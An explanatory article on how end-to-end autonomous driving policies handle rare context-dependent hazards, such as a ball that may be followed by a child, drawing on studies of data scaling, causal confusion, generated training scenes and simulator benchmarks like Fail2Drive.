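# How end-to-end driving policies handle rare hazards whose meaning depends on context

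## What is a context-dependent hazard, and how does an end-to-end policy handle one?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's sensors into a planned path and speed. It learns mostly from recordings of people driving. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes similar programmes at Rivian and NVIDIA. Some of the hazards these policies meet very rarely are context-dependent, which means that the right response to an object or event depends on where it is, how it moves and what happened before. For example, a traffic cone may close the lane or stand beside it, and a school bus at the kerb calls for a different response when its stop arm is out.

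The standard example of a context-dependent hazard is a ball that bounces into the road ahead of a car doing 30 km/h along a residential street with parked cars on both sides. A practice question for New Zealand learners, drivingtests.co.nz's *You are driving past a line of parked cars*, offers four responses: carry on, carry on and flash the headlights, swerve, or slow down and prepare to stop. The correct answer is to slow down and prepare to stop, because a child the driver cannot yet see might run after the ball. The ball alone would be little reason to brake, since it would do the car little harm.

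The right response depends only loosely on the object itself, as changing one detail at a time shows. A beach ball takes up far more of the camera image than a tennis ball, but the reason to slow is the same, since a child may be chasing either one. A marble could come from the same child, but hardly any driver would notice it. A plastic bag can match the ball in size and speed, but people seldom chase bags into traffic, and braking hard for one risks a rear-end collision. A ball that has lain in the gutter since yesterday is just litter, but if a ball lies still in the lane while a child stands on the kerb looking at it, the driver should be more careful than for most rolling balls.

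Time changes the response too. Suppose the ball crosses the street and disappears under a van. One second later the road is empty and the driver should still be going slowly. Ten seconds later the road is just as empty, and if no child has appeared the driver should probably be on the way again. The two views could be identical. (Researchers call two versions of a scene that differ only in the feature under test a counterfactual pair.)

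### Immediate, latent and lapsed hazards

Road-safety agencies use the word "hazard" broadly. Transport for NSW's *Hazard Perception Handbook* (2021) applies it to any possible danger that might lead to a crash, which takes in both the child and the ball. For the purpose here it helps to divide hazards by their stage:

- An immediate hazard is visible and already in conflict with the vehicle's path, such as a child running into the lane.
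- A latent hazard is a danger that is not yet visible but that the scene gives reason to expect. Once the ball has appeared, the child who may be behind the parked cars is one.
- A lapsed hazard is one that has ended, so that normal driving is right again.

When a ball rolls into the road, the ball is the trigger, the visible event that signals the hazard, and the hazard is a child who may run after it. The hazard can outlast the trigger, because the ball may be off the road in two seconds while the child needs four to reach the road. No formula gives the exact moment when the hazard ends. A driver who can see that the whole pavement is empty of children has reason to speed up sooner than one whose view is blocked by a row of vans.

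In their theory test, British learner drivers have to recognise when a harmless object becomes a hazard. The government's page *Hazard perception test* defines a developing hazard as something that would cause the driver to take action, such as changing speed or direction. In its example, a parked car does not count as a developing hazard until its indicator flashes and it begins to move off.

After inferring from a ball that a child may follow, the policy must still choose a response. The post *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem* repeats a 2012 remark that artificial intelligence could not yet make that inference. It treats the remark as out of date and says the hard part is programming the car's response. That seems right for latent hazards in general. Halving the speed for 50 metres adds about six seconds to the trip, while an emergency stop for every ball would itself cause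 accidents.

### How a modular system treats the ball

The older way to build a self-driving vehicle is as a modular system, in which separate parts for perception, prediction and planning pass defined data to one another. Perception detects the ball in the sensor data, draws a box around it, assigns it a class, and estimates its velocity by tracking the box from frame to frame. Prediction forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. Planning then searches for a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of the forecast positions, and a controller converts the result into steering and braking.

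A modular driving system can lose context each time one module passes its output to the next. In a simple version, the detector uses a fixed list of classes, and if the list doesn't include balls, it may label both the ball and the plastic bag "unknown object". The tracker outputs only position, size and velocity, so it can't record that a pair of feet is visible beneath a parked car. It also deletes the ball soon after the ball disappears from view. The prediction module covers only objects that perception has detected, so it produces no path for a child whom no sensor has picked up. The planner checks whether the car and the ball will collide. If the ball will clear the lane in time, holding 30 km/h is correct given the planner's inputs.

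Every part in that sequence can do its own job well while the vehicle drives badly. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that planners may work from simplified data that leaves out information in the sensor stream.

Engineers can fix the ball case by adding a class for balls and a rule that raises the estimated chance of a pedestrian for some seconds after a ball appears. But Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the range of driving situations as effectively unbounded, so nobody can write a rule for each. The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together matter for safety. Modular systems still have one advantage, which is that engineers can inspect the data passed between the parts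 to find out which part failed.

### How an end-to-end policy produces a plan

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that turns raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that when a plan is wrong during training, the training software can compute how much each internal weight contributed to the error and adjust all the weights together, including those that process the images. If feet beneath a parked car help to predict when human drivers slow down, training can in principle make the network sensitive to feet, even though no engineer created a data field for them. Many current designs still keep internal maps or lists of objects, as Guan and colleagues point out, but they count as end-to-end because training adjusts those parts to improve the final plan.

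NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a research model with open weights, is a good worked example because *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens at each stage, based on the released code.

The model receives the four most recent images from each of four cameras, taken at ten frames per second. It also receives the ego history, a record of the vehicle's own movement made up of 16 positions and headings from the past 1.6 seconds, and a text instruction to produce reasoning and then a trajectory. Most policies also need some form of route, because the correct steering at a junction depends on where the vehicle is going. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), Alpamayo gained navigation guidance with version 1.5.

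These inputs limit what the policy can take into account. Four frames at that rate cover 0.4 seconds, so a ball that left the road ten seconds ago appears in none of the images, and the ego history contains only the vehicle's own motion. Other systems keep a longer history, such as version 14 of Tesla's software, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as keeping a compressed record of several seconds of driving. Small objects can also be hard to detect. In the image from a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 120 degrees, a 40 cm beach ball 20 metres away is about 18 pixels wide, by rough arithmetic, and a marble at the same distance is less than one pixel wide.

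The software cuts each image into small square patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. A language model processes the vectors with the ego history and the prompt, then writes a short explanation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For the ball, it might write that the vehicle should slow because a ball has entered the lane.

A second network, the action decoder, produces the motion. It starts from a random sequence of 64 pairs of numbers, each an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) for one tenth of a second. It refines the sequence in ten rounds, each time using the language model's stored intermediate results for the images, the ego history and the written explanation. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the pairs into a trajectory, a timed list of positions and headings covering the next 6.4 seconds. A plan to slow for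 the ball would appear as negative accelerations early in the sequence. An acceleration of −2 m/s² in the first twenty pairs, which cover two seconds, would slow a car from 30 km/h to about 16 km/h.

The same scene can yield different trajectories on different runs, because the decoder starts from random numbers and the choice of words is also partly random. One trajectory planned in response to one ball is therefore weak evidence about a policy.

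The cycle then starts again with new images. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model under its earlier name, reports that one full pass took 99 milliseconds in on-vehicle tests, fast enough for about ten plans a second. At that rate, the vehicle follows only the beginning of each plan before the next replaces it. Nebot and Berrio Perez put Tesla's loop at 36 cycles a second. Frequent replanning lets a policy correct a poor plan once the child comes into view, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

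NVIDIA now describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres and that developers use to derive smaller models for vehicles. The research model's behaviour is therefore not that of any car on sale. A deployed vehicle may also have a rule-based safety layer, a separately programmed component that checks, limits or overrides the learned plan.

### What training rewards, and what a language model adds

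Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what recorded drivers did. In its basic form, behaviour cloning, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a recorded situation, $a$ is what the driver did in it, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the policy's output for the same situation, and $\ell$ measures the distance between $a$ and $\pi_\theta(s)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all recordings.

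This expression has no term for a child or for danger. If the recorded driver slowed for the ball, a plan that slows in the same way scores well, whatever features of the scene produced it. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore calls imitation a proxy for what the expert was trying to achieve. The recording is also only one person's choice on one occasion. Another careful driver might have braked a little earlier or less hard, and a simple distance measure would count that difference as error. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, usually in simulation, and training reinforces those that score well on explicit goals such as avoiding collisions.

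A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as Alpamayo, is an end-to-end policy built on a pre-trained vision-language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as $\mathbf{a}_t = H(F(\mathbf{x}))$, where a vision-language model $F$ processes the inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and an action head $H$ turns the result into a driving action $\mathbf{a}_t$. VLAs are attractive for rare hazards because $F$ is trained on a great deal of text and many images before it processes any driving data. That material very probably includes sentences about children chasing balls, so the link between a ball and a child need not come from driving logs alone. Some VLAs also write out their reasoning, which engineers can read after a failure.

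Whether the link reaches the brakes is another matter. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out two training losses for Alpamayo. One rewards the model for giving high probability to each token of a reference explanation:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the explanation in order, $x$ is the input, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to a token given the input and the earlier tokens. This loss falls as those probabilities rise. The other loss trains the action decoder to turn random noise into the recorded motion, given the inputs and the explanation. Neither loss directly measures whether the explanation and the trajectory agree, and NVIDIA added a reinforcement learning stage partly to reward that agreement.

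### Judging the response

Open-loop testing scores a policy's plan against a recorded scene. The evaluator feeds in the images from just after the ball appeared and measures how far the policy's planned trajectory is from the one the human drove. This requires few resources and uses real images, but the recording doesn't change in response to the plan, so the test can't show what would have happened next. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, normally in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. If it brakes late, the ball is closer in the next images and the car is still moving fast. However, simulators are not fully realistic, so good behaviour in one may not carry over to the road.

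Late braking also illustrates distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets. The shift can come from a new kind of ball, an unfamiliar street, or the policy's own errors. For example, if every recorded driver had slowed by the time the ball was ten metres away, a policy that brakes late has no recorded example of how to recover from reaching that point at full speed. Small errors can therefore compound, which open-loop tests don't detect.

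A fair test also has to count overreaction, which is braking or swerving for something that needs no response. Drivers know sudden braking of this kind as phantom braking. A policy that stopped for every small moving object would pass any test made up only of cases where a child follows a ball into the road, but it would also stop needlessly for a moving bag.

The hope behind end-to-end driving is that a policy will learn human caution that nobody wrote down. People slow down near a school at three in the afternoon, or when a ball appears, but few could state the rule they follow. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that policies trained on enough such driving learn its implicit conventions.

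A policy may learn to rely on shortcuts, features that accompany the right action without causing it. In the recordings, drivers who slow for a ball may also be on narrow streets, among parked cars, and already losing speed, and the policy could use any of these as a cue. Such a policy would slow for the ball in the scenes it learned from, but might not slow when the same ball rolled across a wide, empty road.

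## Can a policy learn rare hazards from more driving data?

More recordings could fix a policy that slows for balls only on narrow streets, if enough of them show balls elsewhere. Such scenes are very rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for difficult scenes in 6,391,012 miles of logs from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles (0.1%), and human reviewers accepted about 30% of that. This leaves 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the contest page for the resulting dataset, gives 0.003%, but the paper's figures work out to 0.03%.

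The 0.03% covers long-tail scenes of every kind, which Xu and colleagues sort into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, hand-picked "spotlight" scenes, and others. Most of the filters are written rules that run on labels Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as each object's position, track and predicted movement, and the map. One rule selects scenes where pedestrians cross while hidden by something, and another selects scenes with an open car door on a narrow road. For the spotlight category, the team used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to search for unusual objects.

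These rules could miss a ball that no child follows. The debris rule covers objects that could damage the car, such as a large box or broken glass, and the pedestrian rules apply only when a pedestrian is present. But to learn caution about latent hazards, a policy needs recordings of drivers who slowed for a ball when no child came.

### What ten million clips would contain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ball followed by a child appears once in every million clips of driving. A developer with ten million clips then has ten examples. If the ball can have three sizes, three colours and two kinds of motion (rolling or bouncing), and the hazard can have two lapse states (the danger is still live, or it has ended), there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Ten examples can cover at most ten of them, and if the clips fall at random, about 27 combinations will have no example. The developer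 would need about 150 million clips, on average, to see every combination at least once.

Rare clips also contribute little to the average loss that training lowers. Even if the error on each ball clip is a hundred times the error on an ordinary clip, the ten ball clips make up only 0.01% of the total error. A 1% improvement on ordinary driving would lower the average about a hundred times as much as eliminating the error on all ten ball clips.

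More driving data may help with rare hazards because a network doesn't have to see every combination. After training on thousands of red and blue cars, it may have learned that colour rarely matters, and it could apply that lesson to balls. But it can also apply wrong lessons to new cases.

### Fitting the data for the wrong reason

Researchers call an imitator's reliance on a shortcut causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same videos, but one receives them with the dashboard masked. The other receives the whole view, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both reach a low training error, but the network with the dashboard view drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

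Testing on recordings left out of training doesn't reveal the fault, because people drove in those recordings too, so the light and the braking still occur together. The light stops being a usable cue for braking only when the policy drives, because it then stays off until the policy itself has braked. Imitation learns $p(A \mid X)$, the chance of action $A$ when the driver's view is $X$. To handle its own mistakes, a policy needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the chance that the driver would take action $A$ if someone had set the scene to $X$. For example, if someone switched on the brake light by hand, the driver would carry on as before.

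Extra information can make an imitator drive worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's own past path. The policy with the record fitted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when driving it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the policy without it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as the "copycat problem", in which the imitator repeats its own previous action. A policy with this fault could keep its speed when a ball appears because it was keeping its speed a moment before.

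In the simple control tasks and video games that de Haan and colleagues tried, policies with a misleading input either needed many more demonstrations than policies without it or failed to catch up. This problem looks serious for rare hazards. If nine of the ten ball clips come from narrow streets, the network can learn only from the tenth that the ball matters rather than the street's width, and that clip has almost no effect on the average loss.

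De Haan and colleagues propose intervening to remedy this. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. Then they find the right set by letting some of these policies act, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. For the ball, that would mean asking a driver what to do on the same street with and without it. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem, and uses records of where people look to guide a network's attention.

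### What happens as the data grows

Studies of data scaling train the same policy on larger and larger datasets and fit a curve to its error. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this at NVIDIA with a simple camera-based policy and ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the end of each three-second plan lay from where the human driver had actually been. Their curve has the form

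$$y = \epsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c}$$

where $x$ is hours of data, $y$ is the error as a share of its highest value, and the fitted constants are $\epsilon_\infty = 0.543$, $\beta = 1.358$ and $c = -0.396$. The first constant is a floor that no amount of data would get below. At 8,192 hours the formula already gives about 0.58, so little of the possible improvement is left. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000, which is 33 times everything they had. They add that such estimates have tended to be optimistic.

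Uncommon manoeuvres improved less than lane keeping as the data grew. In this dataset, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes. With all the data, the average error was 0.88 m for lane keeping, 1.54 m for lane changes and 1.73 m for turns. The fitted curves level off at about 55% of the starting error for lane keeping and 64% for lane changes. The gap is less clear at the end of the range, where the last doubling of the data cut both errors by about 2.5%. A larger network helped the uncommon manoeuvres more. It needed 64% less data to match the small network's best lane keeping and 78% less to match its best lane changes, so the small network was limited partly by its capacity and not only by the amount of data.

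Lane changes are still everyday events. They are about a hundred times as common in that dataset as all long-tail scenes combined are in Waymo's logs, so these results provide little direct evidence about hazards such as balls or stop arms.

They also come from open-loop tests. When Naumann and colleagues let the policies drive in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic, the distance between failures levelled off near 1 km after 256 hours of training data. The model was small and had no memory of earlier images, so the exact plateau probably doesn't apply to current policies, but other researchers had also found that better plans didn't reliably lead to better driving.

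Zheng, Yang and colleagues used much more data, about 4 million clips from over 30,000 hours of driving, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their open-loop error fell as a power law, $Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$, so each doubling of the number of clips $X$ cut the error $Y$ by about 12%. In closed-loop tests on 100 reconstructed scenes, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, but the safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Zheng and colleagues suggest that by then, matching the human path slightly more closely no longer affected safety in most scenes.

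The split between open-loop and closed-loop measures may not be universal. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Baniodeh and colleagues found closer agreement between the two in a later study, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They also worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a policy can handle types of scenario that are missing from its training data. They removed two of their 23 types from training (steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn) and then tested the policy on them. With 50,000 training clips, the policy did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million clips, the gap nearly closed, and the policy did better on the highway obstacle than on some of the types it had trained on. They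 attribute this to the policy having learned high-speed driving and low-speed obstacle avoidance separately and being able to combine them.

That is the best reason to think the training data need not cover every missing combination in the ball example. But this depends on both parts being common. Many recordings show children near roads or small objects in the lane, but only those showing a ball with a child behind it connect the two.

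### Adding rare cases on purpose

A developer can also change the mix of clips without changing the total. Zheng and colleagues kept their training set at 2 million clips and included more clips of two scenario types on which their policy performed badly. For highway entry from a side road, increasing the number of clips from 643 to 1,485 cut the error by 16.9%, and increasing it to 2,569 cut the error by 22.8%. For a type of lane change, increasing the number from 4,972 to 7,218 cut the error by 9.7%, and increasing it to 21,836 cut the error by 32.9%.

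This takes far less data than collecting more of everything. If the highway-entry error followed the study's general power law, cutting it by 16.9% would require about 2.7 times as many clips of every kind, or more than three million extra. The team achieved the same cut with 842 extra clips. Highway entry initially made up 0.03% of the training set, so the method can work for scenarios as rare as those in Waymo's long tail. But highway entry is defined by the road layout, which a map can show. It is harder to find more clips in which a driver slowed for a child who never appeared, because someone first has to recognise what the driver was reacting to.

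Automatic mining tends to select images with rare objects. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores each image by adding up the rarity of the objects in it, with a correction so that an image doesn't score highly just for containing many common objects. Such a score would pick out images with balls, but it would be the same for a ball in the gutter as for the same ball in the lane, since the lists of objects are the same.

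Reweighting multiplies the loss on the rare clips without changing the clips themselves. In the invented example, a weight of 1,000 would give the ten ball clips as much influence as 10,000 ordinary clips. The network would still learn from the same ten balls on the same ten streets, and it could memorise them. The weight would also train the network as if the hazard were a thousand times more common than it is, which could plausibly make it overreact.

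The direct evidence from Waymo's dataset is modest. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on the dataset's 2,037 training scenes and scored it out of 10 using human ratings of possible plans. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 on a test set of similar scenes. Adding views from more cameras raised the score by another 0.08.

### Generated scenes

If recordings of a hazard don't exist, software can try to make them. The least ambitious method starts from a real event and fills in what the camera missed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenLongTail* that many rare events are recorded only in dashcam video with a single forward view, while driving policies take input from several cameras. Their software estimates the car's path from the video, then uses a video-generating model to produce the missing views.

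As a test of the result, a fine-tuned Alpamayo drove through 53 long-tail events in AlpaSim, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives. A higher score is better.

| Extra training | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips, plus rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random clips, plus rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

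The generated views were nearly as useful as real ones, but about 85% of the gain in score, from 0.534 to 0.748, had already come from random clips with no special content. Most of Alpamayo's early failures were therefore not failures to understand rare events. It may have needed to adapt to the simulator's images or to the test setup. The rare clips account for the final drop in the collision rate, from 11.1% to zero, which is about six events at most.

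Liu and colleagues then added more clips of rare situations from Waymo's dataset, again with generated views. Scores rose for cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 for complex intersections, leaving the average unchanged. They attribute the fall to a mismatch, since Waymo's clips contain few intersections where cones or a person direct traffic.

Generated data can also fill gaps unrelated to hazards. *FPD-Drive* (2026) added 158,800 generated scenes to about 240,000 existing ones, and nearly all of the new scenes were left and right turns.

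Waymo (2026) announced a "World Model" that generates whole scenes, both as camera images and as readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Examples include a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the system builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. This lets it generate things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as an elephant.

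Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene and, through written prompts, the weather and lighting. In principle, they could produce what the ball example needs, either all 36 combinations on one street or the same street with and without the ball. But Martechvibe, a trade publication, noted that the announcement contained no benchmark comparisons or independent validation. A generated scene also has no human driver whose response the policy can copy, so somebody must decide how much to slow for each ball, how often a child follows, and when the danger is over. A policy trained on such scenes would learn those decisions even if they were wrong.

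### Training in a learned simulator

A simulator can also supply the recovery examples that recordings lack, such as what to do after braking too late. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system, trains its policy this way. The simulator is a neural network trained on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings. It generates the next image from two seconds of video and the car's next movement, so the policy can drive in the simulator and receive images that show the results of its own actions.

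The policy also needs a correct action to learn from at each step. To provide one, the simulator receives one second of the real recording from several seconds later and plans a path from the policy's current position to where the human driver went. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, the path leads back to the human driver's route.

Goff and colleagues also built a simpler simulator, which shifts the pixels of a recorded image to show the view from a slightly different position. The shifting leaves visible flaws that grow with distance from the recorded path, and the policy learned to use them as a clue to the right steering. This repeats the brake-light mistake, even though the simulator was meant to improve on plain imitation.

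The learned simulator helps with distribution shift more than with rarity, because each simulated drive starts from a comma.ai user's recording. The simulator may also lose fine detail. Its images are 256 pixels wide, so in a 120-degree view a beach ball 20 metres away would span two or three pixels. Goff and colleagues report that their policies learned normal behaviour, such as staying in a lane and changing lanes, and run in a real driver-assistance product. Neither result shows how the policies respond to a rare hazard.

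### Borrowing knowledge from a vision-language model

A pre-trained model may already link balls to children, so driving data would only have to teach the policy to use that link. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) tries this approach on Waymo's long-tail dataset. A vision-language model takes images from eight cameras and writes a description of the hazards, a risk level (low, medium or high), a short plan and a reason for the plan. Software converts the text into vectors, and a much smaller network combines them with the images and the car's own past motion to plan a five-second path. The planner limits the weight of the written plan because that plan may be wrong.

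The score on the validation scenes was 6.81 out of 10 with the descriptions and 6.21 without them. That is a much larger gain than Xu and colleagues got from fine-tuning, though the models and test scenes differ. Removing the ego history lowered the score further, to 5.51. The descriptions barely changed the average error in where the plan ended after five seconds, which was 4.81 m with them and 4.82 m without.

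The validation result probably overstates the method's performance, because people had checked the descriptions by hand. Nobody could check them for the official test scenes, where HERMES scored 7.39, ahead of the four systems that Tang and colleagues chose for comparison. Xu and colleagues list several higher scores, up to 7.99 for a system called Poutine. A lightweight network with no language model scored 7.54 in their list. The two lists may not be strictly comparable, since a system called AutoVLA has 7.56 in one and 6.94 in the other. All these tests were open-loop.

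The scores by category fit the idea that pre-trained knowledge helps most in unfamiliar scenes. HERMES had its largest lead over the next-best system in the spotlight category, scoring 6.44 against 5.76, but all five systems compared had their lowest scores in that category.

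## Does the response depend on an object's size, colour or type?

It is hard to tell from recorded drives which features a policy responds to, because the object, the street and the traffic all change from one clip to the next. In a simulator, an experimenter can swap one object and keep everything else. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source simulator that is standard in academic research on closed-loop driving. One route in each pair is an ordinary CARLA route, with nothing new to a policy trained there. The other has the same road and traffic but one change, such as a deer crossing in place of a pedestrian. The changes cover 17 new classes of scenario. The routes average 219 metres, so it is usually clear which scene caused a failure.

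Seven learned policies drove every route three times. Most of the detailed results concern the four that drove the ordinary routes well:

- HiP-AD, which uses six cameras.
- SimLingo, a VLA with one front camera.
- TransFuser++, which combines a camera with lidar.
- PlanT 2.0, which receives no images. The simulator gives it the true position of each object, so it is a learned planner and not a full end-to-end policy.

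The success rate (SR) is the share of routes that a policy completes correctly. The driving score (DS) multiplies the share of the route covered by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}$$

On the changed routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, for a combined score of 62.2.

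The seven policies' success rates were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the ordinary ones. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, from 85.0% to 58.0%. A rule-based expert, which like PlanT 2.0 reads true positions from the simulator, dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its score shows that the routes can be driven safely, not that written rules cope better with surprises.

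The drop depended much more on the task than on the policy. The table gives the relative change in the combined score. The averages come from *Fail2Drive*, except the last, which is simple arithmetic.

| What the changed route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop for something unfamiliar | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
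| Steer around something unfamiliar | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Do something rarely shown in training | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Ignore something harmless | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

In most of the pairs used to calculate the 53.6% figure, the ordinary route is the same road without the hazard. The figure therefore measures how badly the policies handle an unfamiliar hazard, and doesn't isolate the effect of an object's appearance. The pairs that swap one hazard for another are better evidence of whether an object's type matters.

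### Type

When an animal crossed in place of a pedestrian, the response depended on the animal's shape. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ detect objects as well as plan a path, and their detectors were more likely to trigger the right behaviour for animals with long, roughly human legs, such as deer and zebras. The detectors often misclassified or missed compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. In one example, HiP-AD labelled an animal as a pedestrian and drew the box around its legs. These policies seem to have learned what a CARLA pedestrian looks like, and to brake more readily for animals that resemble one.

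A policy can also use a vehicle's type as a cue for how it will behave. In standard CARLA scenes and in the training data, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the policy has priority. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car did the same, even though the car was just as much in the way as an ambulance would have been.

Policies did worse when they had to steer around something new. With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, large and plainly visible to both camera and lidar, the combined scores were between 11 and 23 out of 100. The construction scenes show more precisely what the policies had relied on, because the experimenters removed one part at a time:

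- Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 75.74 to 56.12.
- Without the cones, but with the large warning sign still in place, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0.

Different policies had therefore learned to recognise the same construction site by different parts of it. In training, the sign, the cones and the blockage always appeared together, so none of the policies needed to learn to recognise the blockage itself.

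Another simulator study supports the idea that policies respond to particular objects as well as to free space. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measured the narrowest gap that each policy could usually drive through without contact. SimLingo needed 2.44 metres between a vending machine and street barriers, but 3.38 metres between two parked cars. HiP-AD needed 2.85 metres between the vending machine and barriers, but only 2.51 metres between the cars. A policy that responded only to the width of the gap should have needed a similar width in both settings. However, the obstacles differed in arrangement as well as type, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of type.

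### Why true positions don't prevent the failures

PlanT 2.0 receives a list of boxes instead of camera images, so a failure to see a listed obstacle can't explain a collision, as it might with a camera-based policy. Each box has a position, an orientation, a size, a speed and one of six classes: vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, static objects, stop signs and traffic lights. Pedestrians are listed only while they are moving. The policy also receives the route, the speed limit and a simple map of the road.

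Researchers can edit such a list directly and see how the plan changes. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited a scene with a construction site in the car's own lane. When they moved the site to the opposite lane or to the right of the car's lane, the model still planned a path around it, even though it was no longer in the way. When they kept the site in its original place but deleted the cones, leaving the large warning sign in the lane, the model planned to drive straight through. These open-loop tests used illustrative scenes and did not measure how often each error occurs, but the later fall from 100 to 0 in *Fail2Drive* confirms the result without cones in closed-loop driving.

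These errors are understandable given the training data. PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples of a rule-based expert's driving, and the only static objects on its list were from construction sites that the expert steered around. Whenever a cone was on the list, the expert changed lanes. The network could therefore reproduce the expert's path without comparing the cone's position with the lane, and it seems to have done so.

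The model had also come to use the car's heading as a shortcut. The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when no traffic is coming, so in the training data a car that has already turned outwards always has a clear road. When the researchers rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees in scenes with oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenarios they plotted. This resembles the brake-light example, in which a network learned to brake because a light was on.

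PlanT 2.0 also did badly in *Fail2Drive* scenes where trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road. The policy should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, more than any other policy's, although it had the obstacles' true positions. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to heavy overfitting to the exact sizes and locations of objects in training. They also point out that every obstacle in training could be passed. The model had many examples of driving around a box in its lane but none of waiting at a fully blocked road, so better perception wouldn't have helped.

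TransFuser++ lost only 26.7% on the blocked roads, but it didn't stop reliably either. In one example it correctly detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed, and hit it.

Some policies do stop at a closed road when the obstacle is familiar. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars closer and closer together until they shut the road completely. At the four narrowest widths, which the researchers classed as blocked, TransFuser++ and TFv6, a newer policy with a camera, lidar and radar, each stopped in all 12 runs. HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive, another recent policy, never stopped. One trained version of PlanT 2.0 stopped in three runs, and two others never stopped.

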